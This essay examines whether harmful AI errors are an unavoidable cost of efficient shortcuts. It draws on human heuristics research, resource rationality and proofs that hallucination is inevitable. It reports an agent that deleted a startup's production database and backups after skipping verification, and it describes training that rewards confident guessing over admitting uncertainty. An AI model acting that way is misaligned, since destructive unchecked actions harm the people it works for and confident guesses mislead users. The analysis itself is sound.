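# Are safety-relevant errors in capable AI an unavoidable cost of heuristic efficiency?

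## The dispute over human heuristics and the question it raises for AI

People judge most things by mental shortcuts, which sometimes lead them wrong. Since the 1970s, psychologists have argued over whether the resulting errors are defects in human reasoning or a reasonable trade-off for deciding quickly with little information. The same question now applies to large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they make errors that look much like the human ones. It matters in practice because some of these errors do harm, and engineers want to know how many they can remove.

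One such error spread across social media in February 2026. In the original post, a user who wanted to wash a car asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

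Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models that anyone can download and inspect. They also asked about going to a coffee shop, where the right answer does depend on distance. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance along a similar curve in both cases, and the need to bring the car only lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount. In six models this was too little to change the answer at short range, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh was right at every distance, but mostly because its preference for walking was weak even for coffee ten metres away. More recent models do better on the whole. One test used 100 everyday scenarios of this kind, each with one version where the hidden requirement applies and one where it does not. The best of ten models was slightly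 better than the human raters at telling the two versions apart. But when the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

"If it is near, walk" is a heuristic, a procedure that saves effort or data by ignoring part of the available information. *Homo Heuristicus*, a 2009 review by the psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton, describes how a baseball outfielder catches a high ball. The player fixes their gaze on the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This brings them to where the ball comes down, without any need to estimate its velocity, its spin, or the wind. The car-wash models fit the definition only loosely, because they gave the hidden requirement too little weight rather than ignoring it.

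### Errors against the laws of probability

The modern dispute starts with a 1974 article, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman compared judging a probability with judging a distance by eye. People take a blurred object to be far away. The rule has some validity, because distant objects do look less sharp, but on a hazy day it makes everything seem too far off. They claimed that people judge probabilities in the same way, by a few rules that are useful in general but wrong in predictable circumstances.

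Calling a judgement wrong requires a standard, and Kahneman and Tversky took theirs from logic and probability theory. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update probabilities on evidence, the odds on "engineer" for a given sketch should be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first group. The two groups gave essentially the same answers. Participants used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, but when given a deliberately uninformative one, they put the chance at one half regardless of the proportions. Psychologists call a systematic departure from a stated norm, like this one, a cognitive bias.

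Anchoring is the best-known example. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% among those who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. The effect occurred even though everyone could see that the number came from a wheel, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce it.

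An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second; the true value is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little. The link between saving effort and making an error is easy to see here, because a student with time to finish the multiplication would get the right answer. The wheel of fortune is a harder case, because it is not obvious what effort anyone saves by relying on a random number.

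Language models also show anchoring-like effects in numerical estimates and negotiation. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models with low confidence in their answers were susceptible to anchoring even when those answers were accurate.

### When ignoring information improves the prediction

Gerd Gigerenzer, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, has spent much of his career opposing the conclusions that others drew from this work. He and Brighton grant that Tversky and Kahneman always called heuristics useful. But they complain that virtually every experiment set out to show people violating some law of logic or probability, and that "heuristic" therefore came to mean shoddy thinking.

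They object partly to the choice of test questions. In a well-known study, Tversky and Kahneman asked participants whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often in the first or the third position of English words. Two thirds of the participants favoured the first position for most of the letters, but all five are more common in the third. Most consonants are more common in the first position, however, so always answering "first" works well for consonants in general even though it fails on these five.

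The same caution applies to tests of AI. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions whose numerical details distract from a physical or institutional impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of twelve models avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. However, when building the test, Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong model failed and rewrote the ones it passed. They present the test as a way to expose weaknesses and don't estimate how often those weaknesses matter in everyday use.

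The deeper part of the reply is about accuracy. The usual defence of a heuristic is a trade: it costs less effort and gives a somewhat worse answer. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that often there is no trade to make, because the procedure that ignores information gives the better answer, and would still do so if information and computation were free. The argument rests on a standard result in statistics:

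expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose we draw many samples of the same size from the same world and fit the same procedure to each. Every sample yields a slightly different prediction. Bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the truth. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Noise is the scatter in the observations themselves, which no procedure can predict. The formula comes from writing each prediction error as the sum of three parts (the average prediction's distance from the truth, this prediction's distance from the average, and the noise), squaring that sum, and averaging the result. The cross terms average to zero.

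For prediction, only the total error matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crude rule is off by 2 degrees on average and its predictions have a variance of 1, while a flexible method is right on average but its predictions have a variance of 9. Leaving noise aside, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 4 + 1 = 5 for the crude rule and 0 + 9 = 9 for the flexible method, so the crude rule predicts better despite its bias.

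Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with London's mean daily temperatures for the year 2000. They drew random samples of 30 observations and fitted polynomial curves to them. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, and each further degree allows the curve one more bend. Curves with more bends fitted the 30 points more closely, but predictions of new observations improved only up to degree 4 and then got worse.

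The true curve for real weather is unknown, so Gigerenzer and Brighton repeated the exercise for an imaginary place where the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A degree-2 curve is biased because it can't match that pattern, while a degree-10 curve can match it exactly and has no bias. But when both were fitted to 30 noisy observations, the degree-2 curve predicted better, because the degree-10 curve also fitted the noise and so changed shape from sample to sample.

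They find the same thing in models of human choice. Take-the-best is a heuristic for deciding, say, which of two cities is larger. It checks cues, such as whether a city has a major-league football team, in order of how often each has been right, and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two cities. Across 20 data sets, it predicted more accurately than multiple regression, the social scientist's standard tool, while using an average of 2.4 cues to regression's 7.7.

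### The objection from the environment

In 2003, Nick Chater and three colleagues tested take-the-best against a neural network and other demanding methods. The heuristic did about as well as the others when the methods could learn from up to about 40% of the cities, but the demanding methods did better with more data. Brighton later objected that the test had included the cities the methods had learned from, which favours any method that memorises. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

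That may settle this one dispute, but it hardly settles the general worry, which Gigerenzer and Brighton's own evidence supports. They built two artificial environments and compared take-the-best with a more laborious variant that accounts for how the cues depend on one another. Take-the-best did better in one environment and worse in the other. It was unbiased in both, and the difference came almost entirely from variance.

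They accept the point and build on it. They argue that no heuristic is good or bad in itself, and that researchers should study which heuristic suits which environment. They call this fit ecological rationality. Sparse and noisy observations favour simple rules.

This seems right as far as it goes, but it defends a particular heuristic only if one knows where the heuristic will operate and something switches to another rule when the surroundings change. Gigerenzer and Brighton admit that how the mind does this switching is far from fully understood. The problem is harder for a chat assistant, because users can type anything. "If it is near, walk" suits nearly every question about walking or driving, but it fails when someone wants to wash their car at a nearby car wash, because the car has to get there too. The statistical argument also transfers awkwardly, because a language model learns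 from an enormous amount of text rather than 30 temperature readings. Even so, it may have few relevant examples for unusual situations, and those may well be the situations in which a simple rule fails.

Gigerenzer and Brighton also object that psychologists have used "representativeness", judging by resemblance, to explain both why gamblers expect black after a run of red and why basketball fans expect another basket after a run of baskets. Because the term can explain opposite expectations, it rules nothing out. The same objection applies to saying that a model erred because it "used a heuristic", until someone specifies the rule and tests what it predicts. The distance curves for the car wash are a modest step towards this, but they describe only how answers depend on questions, not what happens inside the model.

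Resource rationality is an attempt to reconcile the two sides. It judges a procedure by how well it uses limited computation, counting the computation used against the result. A student who multiplies for five seconds and then guesses ends up far from the correct answer, 40,320, but may still have made the best possible use of five seconds. So Tversky and Kahneman can be right that the estimate departs from the norm in a predictable direction, while Gigerenzer is right that the shortcut was sensible. The reconciliation is incomplete because Gigerenzer and Brighton object to older theories of this family, which still treat more information as better, apart from the effort of obtaining and using it. For AI, limited computation becomes a weaker justification for shortcuts as computing gets cheaper, whereas reducing variance justifies them for as long as the data are thin, however fast the computer.

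### How a language model comes by its shortcuts

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a vast collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, so it is much larger when that probability is close to zero than when it is moderate. Training favors true sentences only to the extent that people write them. Learning any regularity that helps prediction lowers the penalty, and the association between short distances and walking presumably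 helps.

Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant. Usually they first train it to imitate example answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people comparing answers, from a second model that predicts such comparisons, or from an automatic check, such as running code to see whether it works. The model improves at whatever the score measures, which may not be what the developers intended.

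Scale means the size of a model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. It does not include test-time computation, which is the computation a trained model uses on one task. A model can use more test-time computation by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

A person who takes a shortcut saves effort at that moment, but a typical language model does roughly the same amount of computing for each token it writes, whether the question is easy or hard. A shortcut within a single step therefore saves no computing at that step. Any saving would have come earlier, during training, when a simple rule reduced the training loss and a more complicated one would have taken more data or parameters to learn.

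### Safety-relevant errors and three senses of "unavoidable"

A safety-relevant error is a wrong output or action that can cause harm outside the task itself, such as bad medical advice. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) had GPT-4o-Mini play a patient and tested six models, including GPT-4o-Mini, as the doctor. The cases came from 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one condition the patient described the case neutrally. In the other the patient believed in a wrong answer and stressed whatever supported it, but still gave the contrary facts. Accuracy was 7 to 39 percentage points lower in the second condition. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 64% to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, and GPT-4o dropped from 82.3% to 73.8%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the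 results don't show how current systems would perform, but the set-up isolates the error well. Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of the wrong answers matched the patient's belief. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with three wrong options about a third would match by chance.

Errors can be more abrupt when an AI takes actions. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with the backups. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the model later wrote it had guessed and skipped verification. That explanation is poor evidence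 that a heuristic caused the deletion, because the model composed it after the event. The agent also had access to the live system, and the same mistake on a test copy would have been harmless.

Was either error unavoidable? The word has at least three meanings, and people who disagree about AI errors are often using different ones.

An error is unavoidable in principle if no system of the stated kind could be free of it. The noise term in the formula above is an example, because no forecaster, however clever, can predict the part of tomorrow's temperature that is random given the information available. A forecaster with better instruments faces less noise, so whether an error is unavoidable always depends on what the stated kind of system can know and do.

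Other errors can be avoided, but only by using more computation or data, or by making the system less useful. A richer model can reduce bias, and more data can reduce variance. Much of the medical error also seems avoidable. When Zuo and colleagues passed the finished conversation to a second model, one designed to reason at length before answering, accuracy under the biased condition rose by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models. The second model differed from the first in more than reasoning time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Restricting what a system does can also prevent errors, but it makes the system less useful. An assistant that declines every medical question never misdiagnoses anyone, but it doesn't help patients either. An agent that asks permission before each step will rarely delete a database, but it will get little done.

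The remaining possibility is that an error can be avoided by changing the objective. Such an error occurs because training or grading rewards it, and it would persist in a larger model under the same reward. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is the better policy, and a model trained on such tests will guess. More computation may make the guesses better, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess.

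Part of an error may be irreducible, another part may shrink with more data, and a third may exist only because graders liked it. Each claim needs different evidence. Showing that an error is unavoidable in principle takes a proof. Measuring the error at several levels of data or computation can show whether it shrinks as either increases. To show that the reward is responsible, developers have to change the reward and see whether the error goes away. Tversky and Kahneman ran a version of this last test on people by paying them for accuracy, and the anchoring stayed. But payment changes only what a person has to gain from an answer, while changing the reward in training changes the parameters that produce the answer. The human result therefore gives little reason to expect the same of machines.

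## When an error is the best use of limited computation

Sometimes the time needed to prevent a mistake is worth more than the harm the mistake does. A system that makes the best use of its time will keep making such a mistake, because preventing it would leave the user worse off. This is the best argument for accepting errors as a fair trade for efficiency. Unlike Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument about variance, it applies only where further thinking would take substantial time or computation.

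The economist Herbert Simon began this line of thought in the 1950s. In the standard theory of rational choice, a person takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of its possible outcomes averaged by probability. The theory leaves out the effort of finding that action. Simon argued that a rational strategy has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind, an idea known as bounded rationality. He suggested taking the first option that is good enough. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, they can take it without looking at the other five.

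That leaves open how good is good enough. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian offered a stricter standard, bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Time matters because the world keeps changing while the program computes. A chess program, for example, loses if its clock runs out before it finds the perfect move.

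Lieder and Griffiths apply this standard to people. For a brain that can carry out a set H of procedures, the best procedure h is the one that maximises

expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of running h

The cost is what the person could have gained by using the same time and mental resources elsewhere. The averages are taken over the situations the person might face. A second version of the definition also averages over the environments they might be living in, given what they have learned. People don't have to solve this problem in their heads, which would often be harder than making the original decision. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have mostly solved it already, and that the solution is often a crude rule with predictable errors.

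### Anchoring as stopping early

In *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of his doctoral dissertation, Lieder applies the idea to anchoring. He models estimation as a series of small adjustments. A person starts from some number, considers one change at a time, and accepts or rejects each partly at random, in a way that makes the estimates eventually follow the distribution prescribed by Bayes' rule. In one simulation, the starting point no longer affected the estimates after 250 adjustments.

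But each adjustment takes time, and eventually the next one reduces the error too little to justify the time it takes. In Lieder's simulation this point came very early, while the estimates were still biased towards their starting numbers. A person who stopped there would show anchoring while making the best use of their time.

If this is right, anchoring should grow when time is more valuable and shrink when errors are penalized more heavily. Lieder and his co-workers confirmed both predictions in two experiments, with anchors they supplied and anchors participants came up with themselves. These results are in some tension with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the wheel of fortune. Lieder reports that his model also reproduces how the effect of incentives varies with other conditions. The account explains where people stop adjusting,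 but it doesn't explain why they would start from a number on a wheel.

### What the next step is worth

An invented example makes the trade exact. Suppose that a system works on a question in steps, and that after n steps its chance of being wrong is

e(n) = 0.5 exp(−n/10)

It starts with a coin flip, and every seven steps or so halve the error. Each step costs c and a wrong answer costs S, both in dollars, so the expected total cost is

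cn + S e(n)

One more step uses computation valued at c and lowers the expected loss by about S e(n)/10, because the slope of e(n) is −e(n)/10. The system should continue until these two amounts are equal, which happens when e(n) = 10c/S, or n = 10 ln(S/(20c)).

If each step costs a tenth of a cent (c = 0.001) and a wrong answer costs $1, the system should stop after 39 steps, when its chance of error is 1%. By then it has spent about 4 cents on computation, and its expected loss from error is 1 cent. Halving the chance of error again would cost 0.7 cents and save only half a cent, so it is better to accept the 1% chance. If a wrong answer costs less than 2 cents, the system should guess at once.

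If a wrong answer instead costs $10,000, the best stopping point moves to 131 steps, where the system errs once in a million times. That is 10,000 times less often than before, and the computation costs 13 cents instead of 4. When errors fall this quickly with more computation, the cost of computation can justify very few serious errors.

Many processes improve more slowly. The typical error in an average of n independent measurements, for example, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the chance of a wrong answer also falls this way, with e(n) = 0.5/√n, then halving it takes four times as many steps, and cutting it 10,000-fold takes 100 million times the computation. The best number of steps is now (S/4c)^(2/3). For an error that costs $10,000, this is about 18,400 steps, and the system still errs about once in 270 tasks. Reaching one error in a million would take 250 billion steps and cost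 $250 million, to avoid an expected loss of $37.

A third possibility is that the error rate has a floor that more computation can't lower. Suppose the error rate is 0.001 + 0.5 exp(−n/10), which is the first curve plus a constant 0.1%. The best number of steps stays the same, because the constant doesn't change how much the next step reduces the error rate. But when an error costs $10,000, the floor alone causes an expected loss of $10 per task. Missing information can create such a floor. For example, more computation can't reveal the result of a blood test that nobody has done. The remedy is to get the information, let the system decline to answer, or limit the damage, for instance by keeping backups where an AI agent can't delete them.

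| Error after n steps | Cost of an error | Best number of steps | Remaining error | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 exp(−n/10) | $1 | 39 | 1% | $0.05 |
| 0.5 exp(−n/10) | $10,000 | 131 | 0.0001% | $0.14 |
| 0.5/√n | $1 | 40 | 7.9% | $0.12 |
| 0.5/√n | $10,000 | 18,420 | 0.37% | $55 |
| 0.001 + 0.5 exp(−n/10) | $1 | 39 | 1.1% | $0.05 |
| 0.001 + 0.5 exp(−n/10) | $10,000 | 131 | 0.1% | $10.14 |

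Whether safety is achievable with limited computation depends on the shape of the curve, which low-stakes tests may not reveal. After 39 steps, the error rate is 1.0% on the first curve and 1.1% on the one with the floor. After 131 steps, the rate on the curve with the floor is a thousand times higher. Experiments on longer reasoning are needed to find out which curve a real model follows.

### A shortcut tuned to the average

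The system in the example has information about the stakes. Suppose instead that it must use the same number of steps for every task, and that an error costs $10,000 in one task out of 10,000 and $1 in the rest. The average stake is about $2, so the best fixed number of steps on the exponential curve is 46, which leaves an error rate of 1 in 200.

The fixed procedure costs an average of 5.6 cents per task, only slightly more than the 4.9 cents for one that could tell the tasks apart, so an engineer who looked only at the average would see little to fix. But on the $10,000 task, the expected loss from an error is $50, and another 85 steps, costing 8.5 cents, would have reduced it to 1 cent.

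Lieder and his co-workers used a computer search to find the best way of choosing among bets with hidden payoffs. Uncovering a payoff cost the equivalent of 1 cent, and no payoff exceeded 25 cents. In one kind of environment, the best procedure was to check only what each bet paid in the most probable case and take the first bet that paid about 16 cents or more. People often used this procedure where it was optimal. Lieder notes that it suits low stakes and situations in which some outcomes are much likelier than others. Someone using it would miss a small chance of ruin, because they would never check what a bet paid in the less likely cases.

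An efficient shortcut can also lean the other way. Imagine judging an action by picturing ten of its possible outcomes, drawn at random according to their probabilities. A disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would come up in only about 1% of such judgements. Lieder shows that it is better to picture outcomes in proportion to

probability × distance of the outcome's utility from the average

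and then to correct for having pictured the extreme ones too often. With few draws the correction is incomplete, so people should overestimate how common extreme events are. In his data the overestimate did grow with how extreme an event seemed to people. By the laws of probability this is an error, but it makes disasters harder to overlook. Saving effort doesn't have to mean neglecting high stakes, provided that the stakes were part of what shaped the shortcut.

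### Objections from other researchers

Lieder and Griffiths's article appeared with 25 commentaries and a reply. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that people plainly balance effort against risk poorly. People drive drunk and die taking selfies, and parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. Airline pilots use checklists because memory is too unreliable when lives depend on it.

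Lieder and Griffiths reply that their definition concerns average performance over all the situations to which a person is adapted, so a few bad decisions do not refute it. They add that human memory may suit the problems of our evolutionary past better than those of this century. This defence of the theory is reasonable, but it still allows a procedure that is optimal on average to fail in situations where failure is fatal, which is what matters most for safety. The checklist also shows that "the best the brain can do" can change. Once somebody has written down the steps, a few minutes' work can prevent a lapse that used to be hard to prevent.

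Another worry is that the theory can explain anything. When a prediction fails, Lieder and Griffiths' method allows researchers to revise their assumptions about the mind's limits and try again. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev pointed out that enough revisions can make most laboratory behaviour look nearly optimal. Adam Sanborn and colleagues gave the example of people misjudging the probability of combined events, which has at least three explanations: people average probabilities because this copes well with noise, they use a compact way of representing events, or they imagine only a few cases to save time. Each explanation has its own argument for why the error is efficient, though the three supposed limits probably exclude one another.

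In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths say that researchers should measure the limits independently or test them on new data, and admit that this is difficult. They also agree with Rahnev that the method could never prove that people make the best use of their resources. They use optimality to generate hypotheses. This is much more modest than Lieder's summary of his dissertation, where he says he refutes the view that anchoring shows people to be fundamentally irrational.

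The theory is testable, though, because comparisons with the optimum can show that people fall short of it. Lieder and Griffiths cite a study in which people gathered too much evidence before making simple perceptual judgements, and another in which people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time. Such comparisons are most convincing when the experimenter sets the penalties for time and errors. If the penalties are unknown, an error can be called "resource-rational" without much evidence that it is.

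Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues raised a harder case. In a 1975 study, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fake news report that newly found letters showed the New Testament's writers knew he was not. Those who accepted the report then believed more strongly in his divinity. Someone who stops thinking too early should revise a belief too little in the right direction, but these people revised theirs in the wrong direction. Lieder and Griffiths answer by citing existing models of how beliefs polarise. Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected that such models rely on people distrusting the source, and these readers did not distrust it. The objection seems to stand in this case, which suggests that some systematic errors don't come from saving effort.

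Whether an error is the best use of limited computation also depends on whose interests count. The philosopher Matteo Colombo asked what makes something an error when people have different goals, and Lieder and Griffiths answered that we should judge a person's rationality relative to their own goals, limits and surroundings. This works when the person who does the thinking also suffers from the mistake. With an AI service, the company may pay for the computation while the user bears most of the harm.

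In the worked example with the exponential curve and a $10,000 error, a company that bears only 1% of the loss pays $100 per error. Its best stopping point is then 85 steps, where one task in 10,000 ends in an error. Stopping there saves the company less than 5 cents of computation per task but raises the expected loss from errors from 1 cent to $1 per task, nearly all of which falls on the user.

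### Shortcuts learned for a training loss

Some of these objections are weaker for AI. Developers write a network's training objective themselves and can count its computations, whereas psychologists have to guess what the mind is for and how much effort its operations take. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, including Griffiths, 2025) recommends using the training objective to predict a model's errors.

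Researchers tested GPT-4, a model from 2023. Because pre-training rewards predicting text, they expected the model to do better when the right answer was a common piece of text, even on tasks where this shouldn't matter. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, but "30" probably appears more often in writing. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are out of date, but GPT-4's errors followed what its training had rewarded.

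That reward doesn't reflect how much an error harms the user. If a model gives the right digit the same probability in a drug dose and in a football score, the pre-training penalty is the same for both. How much influence a kind of text has depends mainly on how often it appears. Training therefore resembles the system with the fixed number of steps, except that the $10,000 task gets the same weight as an ordinary one.

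The procedure a network learns is not necessarily optimal, even for the training loss. Lieder and Griffiths warn that a procedure becomes well adapted only with enough relevant experience, and that there is little pressure towards the best procedure when many do about equally well. They are writing about people, but both problems seem likely to affect a network in rare situations.

Later stages of training can put a price on thinking directly. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a 2024 method by De Sabbata and colleagues, who trained language models to reason at length only when it helps. The reward for a chain of reasoning was

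log p(correct answer with the reasoning) − log p(correct answer without it) − γ × number of tokens

This is close to Lieder and Griffiths' definition, with γ as the penalty for each token. The trained models wrote short chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. But the formula contains no S, so two equally difficult questions get the same amount of thought whether a wrong answer would cost $1 or $10,000. A developer could multiply the gain in accuracy by the cost of being wrong, but someone would have to estimate that cost for each task, and often only the user knows it.

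## Proofs that some errors cannot be eliminated

More computation reduces many errors, but several researchers say they have proved that no amount of computation or data will remove certain others. Most of these proofs concern hallucination, in which a language model presents a plausible falsehood as fact. One concerns anchoring and the order in which a model reads its input. Each proof applies to a precisely defined kind of system, so its relevance depends on whether the systems that people use, or could build, are of that kind.

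### A truth made to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a language model as any computer program that takes a piece of text and always returns another. They assume that each question has exactly one right answer, given by a rule f that a computer could follow. Developers may train the model on any finite number of correct examples. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it answers at least one question differently from f.

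The theorem covers any list of models, even an infinite one, that a computer could write out. For every such list, there is an f on which every model, at every stage of training, is wrong about infinitely many questions. All existing language models fit on such a list, because their running time grows only at a limited rate as the text gets longer.

The proof adapts Georg Cantor's argument that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. It numbers the models and the questions, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. It then defines the right answer to question 1 as one that differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as one that differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, and model 1,000 is wrong on every question from number 1,000 onwards.

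This recipe defines the truth, f, using the models' own answers. If model 1's output is that Paris is the capital of France, the recipe makes some other answer right. Nothing in the proof connects f to medicine, law or anything else a user would ask about. A program could calculate f by running the listed models and avoiding their answers, but that program isn't on the list. So the theorem shows only that no single way of training suits every conceivable truth.

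Xu and colleagues also name tasks that take too long for any model with limited running time. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40 there are more than a trillion. Such limits apply to every computer, but they don't force a model to state a falsehood, because it can reply that the list is too long. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that once a model answers a single question outside its training data, they can use the recipe to choose a truth that makes that answer wrong.

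From this they conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside help, such as a knowledge base, programmed guardrails or human control. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The definition also covers a pocket calculator's program, and the calculator's failure to compute some f is no reason to distrust its sums.

The exception for knowledge bases is odd for the same reason. Xu and colleagues say the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult a database, because the database supplies information about f beyond the training examples. But a model with a fixed database is just another program, so the recipe works against it too. Databases help because they contain answers to questions people actually ask, and the theorem does not depend on which questions those are.

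### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) wrote *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* partly in reply to people who had taken the theorem to mean that we must live with hallucinations. They accept the theorem and strengthen it by showing that there is one truth on which every possible program is wrong infinitely often. No program can compute that truth, since a program that did would always be right. They then ask how likely an error is.

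Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors. But the chance that a user asks a question the model gets wrong is 1/2²⁰ each time, about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that there is a training method that makes the probability of hallucination as small as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are, given enough correct examples drawn from the same mix of questions that users will ask. Their proof uses a program that stores every question in its training examples with its answer, repeats the stored answer when the question comes up again, and returns a blank for anything new. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many shorter ones, so with enough examples the program will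 have seen nearly everything that people ask.

The amount of data that counts as "enough" is impractically large. With 26 letters and a space there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and most questions are longer than that. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth with length in the worst case unless it relies on some regularity in language or in the truth. They say they don't offer these numbers as a practical requirement. Their result shows that infinitely many errors need not be frequent, but it gives no reason to expect any particular error rate from real data.

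They also argue that engineers already treat errors of vanishing probability as negligible, for example when compressing data. Whether that carries over to safety depends on how many questions a system answers and how much harm each error does. A service that answered a billion questions a day with an error rate of one in a million would make 1,000 errors a day, which would be acceptable in answers about song titles but hardly in answers about drug doses.

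The guarantee also holds only if the future resembles the training data. Bowen Xu (2025) rejects this condition in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. Developers can in principle correct every error that contradicts facts in the training data, because the data are finite. Other errors come from extending past experience to a new case, and Xu considers these unavoidable for any system that faces an unbounded future and tasks that nobody specified in advance. For example, Bertrand Russell's turkey, fed at the same hour every day, still expects food on the day of its slaughter. Training a second model to catch these errors doesn't solve the problem, because the second model also has to generalise.

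Bowen Xu's argument is philosophical, with some formal support from the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is better than another without assumptions about future problems. The argument establishes that finite experience can't guarantee a right answer about a new case. It doesn't establish an error rate, which could be one in a billion. Xu also grants that the world is at least partly stable, and any stability gives some methods an advantage.

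Bowen Xu objects to having the system decline every new question, because nobody wants a machine limited to what it has stored. A machine given 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. That is a good objection to refusing every new question. But the answer here follows logically from those two facts, so the machine could safely give it and still decline where it would have to guess.

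Bowen Xu doesn't count outdated answers, such as naming Chang'an as the capital of China, as hallucinations. The distinction hardly matters for safety, because a dose that doctors have since abandoned can harm a patient even if it used to be correct.

### Why a model that imitates text invents birthdays

The statistical theorems do give an error rate. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an early version. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended it to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". The theorems cover models that have only been pre-trained, and they assume that the training text contains no falsehoods. They show that a model that imitates such text well will still produce falsehoods.

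Their idea is to turn writing into judging. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. Now set a test. Half the time, the examiner draws a valid text from the same source as the training data. The other half, the examiner picks an error at random, with all errors equally likely. The candidate has to decide which kind it is. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

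rate of errors in the model's writing ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, in a special sense explained below.

The factor of 2 comes from considering separately the two mistakes a model can make on the test. One is accepting an error. Any given error appears on the test with probability 1/(2|E|), and a model that accepts it also writes it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high.

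The other mistake is to reject a valid text. Suppose that 30% of real text consists of true statements to which the model gives very low probabilities. Rejecting them produces mistakes on 15% of the test, since only half the items are valid. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own writing must also consist of statements it gives low probabilities. True statements can make up very little of that 30%, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so nearly all of it is errors. The model's error rate is about 30%, again about twice the rate of mistakes on the test.

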